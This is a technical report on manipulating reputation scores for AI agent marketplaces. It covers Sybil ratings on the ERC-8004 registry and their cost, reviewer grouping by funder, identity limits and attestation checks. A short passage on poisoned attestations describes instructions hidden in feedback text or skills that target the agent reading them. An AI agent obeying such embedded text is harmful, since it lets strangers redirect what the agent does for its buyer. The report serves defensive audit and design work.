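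However, Sybil identities can outvote the honest reviewers. Twenty-one Sybil ratings of 100 would set the median to 100 regardless of what the 20 honest reviewers had written, and would cost about six cents in fees on Base.

An attacker who only wants to cross the threshold may need far fewer ratings. Adding five ratings of 100 gives the example agent 25 ratings, 13 of which are 94 or higher, so its median rises to 94. The capped average needed ten added ratings. A median defends well against typing errors, mixed scales and lone attackers, but when honest opinion is divided, it can take fewer ratings to push a median past a threshold than a capped average.

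Neither rule helps much when an agent has only one rating. If that rating is honest, an attacker can control the agent's median by forging two more. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* covered 236,855 rated agents in early December 2026, and 92% of them had exactly one rater. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings it counted.

### Evidence of a real transaction

Xiong and colleagues searched the optional feedback files for proof of payment or a reference to an A2A task or MCP tool. They found neither in 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. They counted files that no longer load as containing no evidence, so some reviewers may have supplied proof that has since disappeared.

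Customers might also have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent a USDC payment of the type x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

This check is lenient because it accepts a payment to anybody. A stricter check would require the reviewer to have paid the agent it rated, but that is hard to verify because several agents often share a wallet, and some receive their money through an escrow account that serves thousands of jobs. In other ways the check is strict, since a reviewer who used a free service, paid by card or paid from a second wallet would fail it.

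Reviewers can honestly leave some kinds of feedback without buying anything. For example, a monitoring service can report that an agent's server is responding, and tags such as "reachable" suggest that some of the feedback is of this kind. The evidence supports the conclusion that buyers can confirm almost none of the feedback, but not that the feedback is false. When a reviewer does cite a payment, whoever decides which attestations to count has to work out how to confirm it.

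### Cost and gain

One perfect rating is enough for the median agent, so the median cost of manipulation is the fee for one feedback record: $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The attacker also needs a funded wallet, which adds a little to the cost.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a forged rating with the x402 payments that agents' wallets had received on Base. They counted a payment only if a single agent was using the wallet at the time. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a forged rating, and the mean was $16.74.

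The ratio is a rough guide to an attacker's profit because it compares the fee with what an agent has already earned, rather than with what the forged rating would add. It also leaves out the many agents with no recorded payments, whose scores are hardly worth forging. But the researchers could not count payments through escrow, so actual earnings are probably higher.

At the median x402 payment of one cent, an attacker who takes the money and delivers nothing breaks even on a forged rating after one extra sale on Base or six on Ethereum. Both numbers are low, but the study has no figures for value at stake on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain, so the cost of forgery can be compared with actual earnings only on Base.

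### Grouping reviewers by their first funder

These tests show that manipulation is possible and cheap. To estimate how much manipulation had already happened, the researchers looked at where reviewers got their money. A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it the blockchain's own currency before it can pay a fee. Someone who owns forty fake reviewers would probably fund all their wallets from the same source.

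The method has three steps:

1. For each reviewer, find the first address that sent it the blockchain's currency.
2. Trace back through any reviewers that funded other reviewers. If wallet A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to the same group.
3. Merge groups across blockchains when the same address funded reviewers on more than one.

The method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. BNB Smart Chain had so few reviewers that its figure represents only 45 wallets.

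Some of the groups behave in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, rating the same agents about eight times each on average. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they submitted 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. This group wrote about 74% of all the feedback on the chain. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

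### Could the method flag honest reviewers?

Grouping reviewers by first funder can link strangers, most likely because of exchanges. An exchange usually sends withdrawals from a wallet it uses for many customers, so two strangers who made their first withdrawals from the same wallet would share a first funder and look like one group. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary wallets. The researchers describe no list of exchange or platform wallets to exclude, in the main text or the appendices, and no trial of the method on reviewers known to be independent.

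Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same error. In the study's data, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Such a platform might also send each new user a few cents for fees, which would make all those users look like one reviewer. The researchers do not report whether Nookplot did so.

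Feedback with payment proofs adds to the doubt. On Base, the method flagged 713 of the 770 records that included a proof (92.6%), the same rate as for records with no evidence. The researchers conclude that payment proofs are currently worthless because anyone can fill in the field with invented data.

The study's appendix on payments matches 669 of the proofs to real payments, all but one of which went to the escrow account of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Only 57 of the 770 records were not flagged, so at least 612 of the 669 must have been flagged. This pattern could come from one operator making hundreds of sham purchases, or from ordinary customers of one marketplace whose wallets had been funded by the marketplace or a partner.

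The method also misses some attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. This is among the clearest signs of automation in the study, but the main count excludes wallets funded by smart contracts. The researchers found these wallets through a separate analysis of behaviour. An attacker could also fund each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. An auditor who excludes exchange wallets to protect honest customers would then miss the attacker's group.

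The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, which is an upper estimate for some kinds of coordination and too low for others. An auditor repeating the study should calculate the result twice, once with all funders and once without known exchange and platform wallets. If the two results differ widely, a shared funder should count against a reviewer only alongside a second sign of coordination, such as identical scores submitted in the same order.

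### Scores after removing flagged feedback

Xiong and colleagues next recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feedback removed | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without any feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents that lost some feedback but kept some | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median change in those agents' scores | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

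Removing the flagged reviewers' feedback left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score. If the method flags many honest reviewers, the measured share of agents without a score is too high. The group of 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain wrote most of the feedback removed there, and its behaviour looks automated regardless of who owned the wallets. But the group rated only 312 agents, while 3,356 lost all their feedback, so the number of agents without a score on that chain depends mainly on the other flagged reviewers.

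Removing flagged feedback lowered the typical score on Ethereum by 11 points, as one would expect if reviewers had been inflating it, but raised the typical score on BNB Smart Chain by about nine points. The rise might be a sign of slander, but it could also have happened without hostile intent. For example, a script that gives every agent a 70 lowers the average when other reviewers give 90. The average also mixes tags, so records that use zero to mean "no" lower it too.

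The researchers did not measure whether anyone lost money because of these ratings, and leave that to future work. Much of the flagged feedback on Base is unlikely to have won a customer, because about 41% of the rated agents there had no registration file, so a buyer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Whoever rated them may have wanted something else, such as a reward for activity.

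Ethereum is more worrying in this respect. Among rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a buyer could hire, 81% had received flagged feedback. Removing that feedback lowered the typical score by 15.9 points for agents that still had a score.

### Who is supposed to filter the feedback

In the earlier draft that warned of fake identities, ERC-8004's designers describe their contribution as making the signals public in a common format, and they expect other parties to build systems that judge the reviewers. They never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. According to CryptoSlate, the design assumes that bought reviews and collusion will occur. On this view, the study criticises the registry for failing at a job that belongs to relying parties and outside services.

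The division of labour is reasonable in principle, since different buyers need different rules. Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness is deliberate, but say that the expected systems for judging reviewers do not yet exist and that any outside service must still use the same unverified records. Zhang and colleagues cite the study's figures as a reason not to rely directly on registry scores.

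The usual advice to buyers is also hard to follow. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) recommends counting only feedback that comes from known clients or includes proof of payment. In May 2026, a buyer who insisted on proof of payment would have found 770 records on Base, two on Ethereum and none on BNB Smart Chain.

Some services do filter. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* weights feedback at 50%, resistance to Sybil attacks at 20%, and validation and reliability at 15% each, so an agent with no marks for Sybil resistance and full marks for everything else would still score 80 out of 100. A buyer that wants to exclude suspected Sybil groups therefore needs to set a separate minimum for that component.

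### Six recommendations and their limits

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to ERC-8004 and similar registries:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, hide agents that fail it from search, and attach no reputation to them.
2. Create a register of tags that fixes each tag's unit, range and direction, and name one tag as the overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, enforce each tag's range, cap each reviewer's influence, and give more weight to scores with many distinct reviewers who supply evidence.
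4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least report how many ratings have such evidence.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
6. Provide a standard Sybil filter that limits influence per principal, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to all wallets with the owner's source of funds.

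The researchers have not built or tested these changes. The live-agent test and the register of tags look like the easiest improvements, because they remove confusion that exists even without an attacker. Developers have already made partial versions of these changes. For example, Nuwa, a modified copy of the registry, limits every value to between 0 and 100.

The other proposals depend on each other. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. A cap on each reviewer would stop that, but an attacker with 1,181 wallets could get around it. Requiring payment raises the attacker's costs only if the attacker cannot pay itself. Filtering by funding source would address both problems, but it would also treat an exchange's customers as one principal with a single small vote.

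Capping the feedback counted from each wallet could also harm honest companies. In the Ethereum discussion thread, a developer describes agents whose payments and feedback are signed by a regulated custodian, a firm that holds its clients' keys. If the custodian signs several clients' feedback with one key, a cap would count those clients as one reviewer.

Bonds have met resistance for a different reason. One participant in the Ethereum thread argues that a bond gives little security without a way to settle disputes, and that one built-in design would not suit the many uses of AI agents. Others in the thread have built bonds and dispute systems as separate services on top of the registry.

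### Whether the standard has changed

ERC-8004 has changed since its first draft, but not every change added protection. In the August 2025 draft, clients kept their ratings in files outside the blockchain. A later draft moved scores onto the chain and required each to be between 0 and 100, which would have blocked the attack that used a single rating of 190. The current version replaced that limit with a field that can record any kind of measurement.

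The current version also no longer requires clients to get an agent's permission before rating it. Developers in the Ethereum thread had asked for this change, arguing that the requirement discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. They were probably right about the attacks, since a dishonest agent would authorise its own fake clients. But an honest client with a complaint had to get permission from the agent it wanted to criticise.

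In September 2026, Singh described the standard as still a draft and warned that its interfaces might change again. Its designers had taken back the validation registry for further work. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back, but their October version still makes its recommendations for a future revision of the standard. An auditor should check the deployed contract as well as the published text, because older drafts with different rules remain in circulation.

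### Running the same audit on a company's platform

The four tests work on any marketplace that turns feedback into a score, but the percentages do not generalize because they come from registries where anyone can write a rating for less than six cents.

A platform operator can run some of the tests better than an outside researcher. It can match each rating to an order in its own database, which shared wallets and escrow made impossible on Base. It can also count each seller's ratings and apply the formula for k to its own threshold. If most sellers are within one or two ratings of the cut-off, the threshold is too sensitive, however carefully the operator checks new accounts.

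The cost of a forged rating needs to be measured again. On a platform that accepts ratings only from buyers, it includes the cost of opening an account that passes the company's checks, the commission on a purchase, and any part of the price that the attacker cannot recover. An operator can estimate this cost by having staff try to forge ratings under supervision, and compare it with what a seller earns from crossing the threshold.

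A marketplace operator can look for shared payment cards, bank accounts and devices instead of shared funders, but these signals can also wrongly link independent users. Employees may all pay with one company card, and students in a residence may share an internet connection. Unlike a blockchain researcher, the operator can ask a sample of flagged users for more information and find out how many are independent before removing any ratings.

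## Limiting how many identities one attacker can use

An operator who confirms that forty accounts belong to one attacker can close them, but the attacker can open forty more unless something limits how many accounts one principal can open. A company can check who is behind each account, but an open registry such as ERC-8004 has nobody to do this, so it needs another way to tell whether two identities belong to different principals.

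### Why strangers are hard to count

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers a network whose members know each other only through messages and cryptographic keys. To find out whether two strangers are different parties, a member can ask a trusted agency, test the strangers itself, or accept those that others vouch for. A useful test demands more resources than a single party could supply. For example, the tester might send each stranger a hard puzzle and allow just enough time for one computer to solve one.

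Similar tests can use storage or bandwidth. Douceur proved that all of them leave gaps:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 members.
- **Tests at different times.** An attacker can use the same computer to pass one test after another, and so create any number of identities.
- **Vouching.** If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker with ten accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
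- **Uncoordinated testers.** If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker with the resources for one identity can obtain 100, by approaching a different group of ten each time.

Testing therefore works only if members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They seem even less realistic for an agent marketplace, where sellers join at all hours and an attacker can rent a hundred servers for an afternoon.

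Some systems avoid the problem by relying on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that oversees address allocation. He warned that a planned change to the addressing system, though unrelated to storage, would weaken the network's protection.

Digital signatures don't limit how many identities one attacker can use. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that an attacker cannot impersonate a registered agent without breaking the signature scheme, but the proof does not cover an attacker who registers many valid identities of its own. How many it can register depends on what registration costs.

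### What honest newcomers pay

Free identities also make whitewashing easy, even for a dishonest seller who uses only one name at a time. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this as a game in which random pairs of players repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

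If names are permanent, everyone can recognise and punish a cheat, and players can cooperate almost all the time. If names are free to replace, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so players have to treat newcomers worse than established members. In the best arrangement that Friedman and Resnick found, established players sometimes cheat newcomers who cooperate with them. The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to:

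1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leaves each round, the average is about 0.95, a loss of 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does appreciably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The loss also falls on honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new identities. In a marketplace, newcomers might have to accept lower prices, smaller jobs or payment only after delivery.

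The model assumes a complete and truthful public record of everyone's behavior. If attackers can forge ratings as well as switch to new names, newcomers would probably need to face a greater disadvantage.

### An entry fee against the profit from one fraud

An entry fee turns the newcomer's cost into a payment. To see how large it has to be, let G be the gain from one fraud, L the honest profit a seller loses while a new name builds up a record, and F the fee for the new name. Fraud does not pay if:

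F + L ≥ G

Suppose an established seller makes $20 a month in honest profit. Under a new name it would make $5 a month for four months and then return to $20, so L is 4 × $15 = $60. If it can take $2,000 for a job and deliver nothing, the fee has to be at least $1,940. An honest newcomer would need 100 months, more than eight years, to earn that back.

If buyers never risked more than $50 on one order, L alone would exceed G and the marketplace would need no fee. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse a fuller version of this trade-off, in which a better reputation attracts more business, making it more valuable to keep but also letting its owner steal more.

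A fee also affects rich and poor sellers differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters 100 times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A fee high enough to deter wealthy players would exceed what a poor player could expect to gain by taking part.

Small fees are more useful against bulk ratings. A $5 fee would not prevent the $2,000 fraud, but it would raise the cost of forty fake reviewers on Base from about 11 cents to $200. The marketplace would have to charge reviewers as well as sellers, but ERC-8004 lets any wallet leave a rating without registering.

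### Other ways to make identities scarce

| Requirement | What it makes scarce | Whom it excludes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Money spent on each identity | Sellers who expect few sales | One fraud earns more than the fee |
| Refundable deposit | Money tied up at one time | Sellers without spare cash | The attacker withdraws the deposit and reuses it |
| Account age | Time before an identity counts | Honest newcomers | The attacker opens accounts early or buys old ones |
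| Proof of personhood | Living people | People who cannot or will not take the test | People sell or lend their credentials |
| Verified legal identity | Documented people and companies | People without accepted documents or who need privacy | The attacker uses shell companies or borrowed documents |
| Domain-based agent name | Internet domains | Sellers without a domain | The attacker registers many domains |

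A refundable deposit has the same weakness as Douceur's tests when they are run at different times, because an attacker can reuse the same money for many identities. An attacker who needs forty identities at once, each with a $50 deposit, must tie up $2,000. If each reviewer can withdraw the deposit after leaving a rating, the same $50 can cover all forty in turn. The marketplace therefore has to hold each deposit for as long as the rating counts. Some systems also confiscate deposits after misconduct, but Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody then has to judge what counts as misconduct.

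Requiring accounts to reach a minimum age delays attackers more than it raises their costs, because forty accounts can age in the same time as one. The delay does hinder attackers who need to return quickly, such as the one who republished a malicious ClawHub skill within a day of its removal.

A proof-of-personhood test gives each person at most one credential. World ID, for example, uses a biometric scan. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such tests control who gets in but not how much influence a participant gains afterwards. The limit also fails if people can resell their credentials, share them or let software use them.

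The Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project, ties an agent's name to an internet domain. Sine (2026) argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the service would let a buyer verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. Agent names tied to domains can help an importer avoid an imitation of a well-known provider, but they do little to limit Sybil identities, because one principal can own any number of domains.

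### Why one person per agent is the wrong target

Suppose a freight company runs 3,000 agents, one for each shipping route, and they all buy text extraction. If the marketplace required a different person behind each agent, the company would have to borrow credentials from 3,000 people who have nothing to do with the work. The rule would encourage the trade in credentials that undermines proof of personhood, and the 3,000 ratings would still reflect one company's interests.

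An agent has no body to scan, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests using model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits to establish uniqueness, but says that no current standard guarantees that two agents are independent. Model fingerprints look like the weakest of these options, since thousands of unrelated companies may use the same model.

Formal definitions of a Sybil can fail to distinguish a large business from an attack. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) assigns every identity to one principal and calls an identity a Sybil if its principal controls at least one other. All 3,000 freight agents are Sybils by this definition, although the company hides nothing. Counting their ratings as 3,000 independent opinions is what distorts a score.

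### Capping influence per principal

A marketplace can let a principal run as many agents as it likes and limit their combined weight. The simplest version averages each principal's ratings and then averages the results:

score = (sum of each principal's average rating) ÷ (number of principals)

Suppose three firms have rated a provider 80, 85 and 90, and an attacker adds forty ratings of 100. The plain average rises from 85 to about 99. With one vote per principal, the score is (80 + 85 + 90 + 100) ÷ 4, or 88.75, which is still below the importer's threshold of 90. If the marketplace also knows that the attacker owns the provider, it can exclude the forty ratings and return the score to 85.

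The cap discards some information from honest buyers. A freight company with 3,000 purchases knows more about a provider than a firm with one, yet each gets one vote. The marketplace could instead let a principal's weight grow slowly with its purchases, for instance as the square root of their number. A principal with 100 purchases would then count ten times as much as a principal with one.

Both rules give principals a reason to hide what they own. Under the square-root rule, an attacker who makes 100 purchases look like they came from 100 separate principals gets a weight of 100 instead of 10. Plain averaging doesn't reward this splitting, but only because it already counts every identity in full.

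To apply a cap, the marketplace needs to know:

- which identities share a principal, though not necessarily the principal's name
- whether a reviewer and the agent it rates share a principal
- when ownership changed, so that each rating counts towards whoever controlled the reviewer at the time
- who counts as the principal when a subsidiary, contractor or hosting platform runs the agent

Grouping wallets by shared funder can suggest some of these links, but honest customers of the same exchange may look related. It is safer to have principals prove which identities they own and to give all unproven identities one shared vote. The forty wallets in the example would then share one vote even if nobody discovered who owned them. However, honest reviewers who stay anonymous would lose most of their influence, and an attacker with many wallets could control the shared vote.

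### Where the Moltbook figures come from

The most widely quoted figures on how many agents one person controls come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, claimed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz's researchers had found that Moltbook left its database open to the public, and they counted the owners listed there. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) repeats the claim.

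That average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner has. Moltbook had no limit on how quickly anyone could register agents, and *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had used an agent to register a million agents. If the 1.5 million includes that million, the rest average about 29 per owner.

Even 29 is probably too high. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program could register an agent with one request, and a human verified it afterwards by email and a post on X. An unverified agent could therefore add to the total without adding an owner. Most registered agents also seem never to have been used. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 agents that had written a post by 9 March, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified only 175,036 distinct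 agents on the site up to 29 March.

The count of 17,000 owners may also overstate the number of people, since one person can have several email addresses and X accounts. Wiz's figures show that registration totals were easy to inflate, but they don't measure how many agents a normal principal runs. To estimate that, an operator would need the median number of agents per verified owner and the sizes of the largest fleets.

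### Binding each agent to a legal owner

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a stricter rule for controlled agent markets. Every agent would have a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory, and its owner would have to verify a legal identity before the agent could trade. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents, so an owner could not avoid it by having one registered agent create a thousand others.

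The case for this rule is strong where large sums are at stake. Verifying owners lets the marketplace link agents that share an owner, which it needs to do to enforce a cap per principal. The marketplace can also apply a ban to the owner's next agent, and a defrauded buyer knows whom to sue. In the $2,000 example, a seller who expects to lose the money in court has little reason to commit the fraud, even if a new name is free.

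The rule offers less protection if the directory records only company names, because someone who can register ten companies cheaply can still obtain ten apparently independent principals. The directory would need to record who ultimately controls each company, which is harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues present the rule as one of many safeguards and have not tested it.

Privacy is a serious objection. If the directory is public and payments are on a blockchain, competitors can see which suppliers a company uses and how much it spends. Friedman and Resnick give more personal examples, such as support forums for people with AIDS. An agent that buys medical or legal advice could expose its owner in the same way. The marketplace could keep legal names private and publish only pseudonyms, but attackers would want to steal its database of names.

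Legal checks would also exclude people whose documents the marketplace does not accept, and would discourage hobbyists who sell a few dollars' worth of services. Reid and colleagues note that no central party can require everyone in an open environment to obtain an identity, so any scheme there would cover only those who volunteer. A company that runs a marketplace can require checks and set their level by the amount at risk, with none for two-cent purchases and full verification for sellers who want to take large orders.

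### One anonymous identity per service

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to limit people to one identity per service without revealing who they are. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, examines a similar compromise for online communities. Friedman and Resnick's version relies on a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it:

1. The principal creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for one marketplace.
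2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request under its real identity and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that it has not already given this principal a credential for that marketplace, and signs the disguised key.
4. The principal removes the random number, which leaves the issuer's signature on the public key.
5. The marketplace verifies the signature and opens an account.

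The issuer knows that the principal has an account, but neither the issuer nor the marketplace can tell which account is the principal's. The issuer could still guess from which new account appears just after it signs a request, so principals should wait a random time before using the credential. The issuer also needs a separate signing key for each marketplace. Otherwise a principal could request credentials for two marketplaces and use both in one of them.

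A company could register all its agents under one such credential, and the marketplace could cap their combined influence without knowing the company's name. If the marketplace bans the account, the company cannot get another credential. But a defrauded buyer still has nobody to sue, so the method suits small payments better than large ones.

Lost keys are hard to handle because the issuer cannot tell which credential it gave to whom, so it cannot cancel a lost one. Issuing a replacement gives a second identity to any principal who lied about the loss, but refusing to issue one permanently excludes honest principals who lost their keys.

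### When an identity changes hands

All of these limits weaken if principals can sell their identities along with their ratings, as Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard allows. Domain-based names have the same problem. Sine describes a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name, and adjusts it to recommend the supplier's own products, with no change visible to the agent's customers.

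Suppose an agent has 200 ratings averaging 95, and its new owner does poor work that earns ratings of 40. If the marketplace treats the record as before, the average falls below 90 only with the 21st bad rating. The marketplace has three main alternatives:

- **Resetting** removes the old ratings from the score. The importer's agent would not pay the new owner until it had earned a record of its own.
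- **Discounting** gives old ratings less weight. If each counts as a tenth of a rating, the average falls below 90 with the third bad rating.
- **Flagging** keeps the score but shows when the agent changed hands. Each buyer then decides how much to trust the earlier ratings.

Discounting limits a long decline in quality, but the score is still 95 on the day of the sale, so discounting gives no protection against a buyer who plans one large fraud. A flag can protect against that if somebody has programmed the purchasing agent to act on it.

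Resetting an agent's record when its token is transferred protects best against dishonest buyers, but it also harms honest owners the most. A firm that takes over a small provider and keeps its staff and software would lose a record that still describes the service. An owner who moves a token to a more secure wallet would also lose the record. Many transfers are probably routine, such as those of the 6,909 agents that the account associated with Nookplot registered and then passed on.

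There is also an economic argument for allowing sales. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which sellers who can sell their names when they retire have a reason to behave well until then. A reset would remove that reason.

The ERC-8004 registry logs transfers, which makes them easy to find, and Xiong and colleagues separately collected those that took place after registration. According to the vendor RNWY, a transfer also clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to verify a new one. But control can also change without a transfer in the registry, as when an owner sells the private key or the company that holds it. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* describes another route, in which a separate "master" token controls the agent. Selling that token gives the buyer control but leaves the ERC-8004 ownership record unchanged.

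Treating recorded transfers harshly would push more sales into these hidden routes. A reasonable default is to flag every recorded transfer, including transfers of any master token, and to show ratings from before and after the transfer separately. Buyers could give the older ratings less weight for two-cent jobs and insist on newer ones for large orders. A marketplace run by a company can also require sellers to report a change of ownership, and check for unreported sales when an account's bank details and login location change at the same time.

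## Deciding which attestations to count

A marketplace that knows who controls each identity still has to decide which attestations to count. A verified company can leave a false rating, and a thief can sign attestations with a key stolen from an honest company. A relying party therefore needs rules for accepting or rejecting each attestation before a scoring rule combines the accepted ones.

### The parts of an attestation

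An attestation has eight parts that a relying party can check. The last column shows their values in a real Ethereum record from QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* (2026).

| Part | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who is making the statement? | The wallet that submitted the feedback |
| Subject | Whom is it about? | Agent 9382 |
| Claim | What does the issuer assert? | A score of 100 |
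| Scope | Which task or quality does the claim cover? | The tags "privacy" and "transparent" |
| Time | When did the issuer make it, and when does it lapse? | 6 February 2026, with no end date |
| Evidence | What supports it? | A one-sentence comment |
| Signature | Which key signed this exact text? | The wallet's key, which signed the transaction |
| Revocation status | Has the issuer withdrawn it? | A flag that the issuer can set |

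The comment is "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments", a general remark with no connection to any work by agent 9382. The file contains no payment or task reference. The explorer also shows a warning that the file doesn't match its hash, but the client may have hashed the uncompressed text. Nobody could have edited the file later, because the record includes all of it in compressed form.

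A valid signature proves which key signed an attestation and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the claim is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a format for signed digital credentials from the web standards body W3C, also distinguishes verifying a credential from believing it. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), all but two of the related specifications had become web standards by May 2025, so a marketplace does not need to invent its own format.

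### Ways to poison an attestation

| Type of poisoning | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| False claim by an honest-looking issuer | Ask for evidence of the task and compare independent sources | A false opinion about a real task |
| Stolen issuer key | Look up the key's revocation status | Statements the thief signs before the issuer notices |
| Stale or replayed statement | Require an expiry date, a unique number and a named marketplace | A statement that goes out of date before it expires |
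| Praise for a different skill | Keep a separate record for each type of task | Praise for easy jobs of the same type |
| Text that instructs the agent reading it | Pass the agent only numbers and approved tags | Hostile text that reaches a person or another program |
| Flooding | Choose the issuers first and limit how much each can add | A flood from many accepted issuers |

When a key is stolen, the issuer needs a way to warn everyone who might rely on it. Under a W3C specification, the issuer publishes a long string of ones and zeros. Each credential has a position in the string, and the issuer changes the digit there to suspend or revoke it. But a thief can backdate a statement to before the theft, so the relying party needs independent evidence of when the statement first appeared, such as the blockchain block that contains it. In ERC-8004, a thief with a reviewer's key can also revoke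 the reviewer's honest ratings, because reviewers use the same key to submit and revoke ratings.

The Ethereum draft that required an agent's permission for feedback shows how to prevent replay. Each permission named the agent, the client, the blockchain and the registry, and set an expiry time and a maximum number of ratings. If the maximum was one, the contract accepted the client's first rating and rejected a second with the same permission. In the current version, each rating is a blockchain transaction, which the network accepts only once. Replay is still a risk for signed files that sellers carry from one marketplace to another.

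Instructions hidden in feedback are easier to block than those hidden in skills. Li and colleagues point out that a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so its data can't be clearly separated from its commands. An agent never has to obey a review, so it doesn't need to read the text. It should still check tags against a fixed list, because ERC-8004 tags are also free text. Responses need the same caution, since anyone can attach one to anyone's feedback. A separate model without access to money could summarise the comments for a person, though hostile text might still distort the summary.

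### Keeping a record for each skill

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes separate "reputation cards" for different types of work. Each entry on a card records the task, the outcome, the date, any later dispute, and how the result was verified. Entries also rate the strength of the verification. Automated tests rank above automated code analysis, and review by an expert who tries to break the work ranks above both. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li have not built or tested the design.

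Their example is a security audit of a smart contract that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, and experts reviewed those audits by hand. The second agent's combined success rate is about 87%, so a single score would probably favour the first agent, even though the security cards favour the second.

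Even after thirty audits, the second agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94% by the usual statistical estimate. Narrow categories increase this uncertainty, and most rated ERC-8004 agents have only one rater. A marketplace could start with a few broad categories and split one only when a mistake in it would be expensive. Chishti and colleagues note that there is no standard vocabulary for describing how somebody verified a task, so two marketplaces might use "expert review" for very different work.

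### How flooding disabled OpenPGP keyservers

OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting and signing messages and software. Each user has a certificate with a public key, and other users can attach signed statements that the certificate belongs to the person it names. A network of volunteer-run keyservers distributed the certificates along with these attestations.

Hansen's *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* explains that keyserver designers in the early 1990s worried that governments might force operators to replace certificates, so they made servers that could add information but never delete it. The servers regularly compared their directories, and a server that had lost a record copied it back from another.

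In June 2019, unknown attackers used this design against two OpenPGP developers, Robert Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. They attached almost 150,000 bogus signatures to Hansen's certificate, about as many as the keyservers could handle. Gillmor's certificate received about 55,000, which took up 17 megabytes. Gillmor reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, usually failed to import the flooded certificate. On a computer that already had it, checking one of his software signatures took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

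The attack worked without requiring anyone to believe the signatures. It also weakened other protections, since a program that can't import a certificate may miss a notice that its owner has revoked a stolen key. Hansen's *SKS Keyserver Network Attack* describes a security guide for activists in Venezuela that told readers to check its signature before trusting it. After the attack, readers who followed this advice were likely to break their software.

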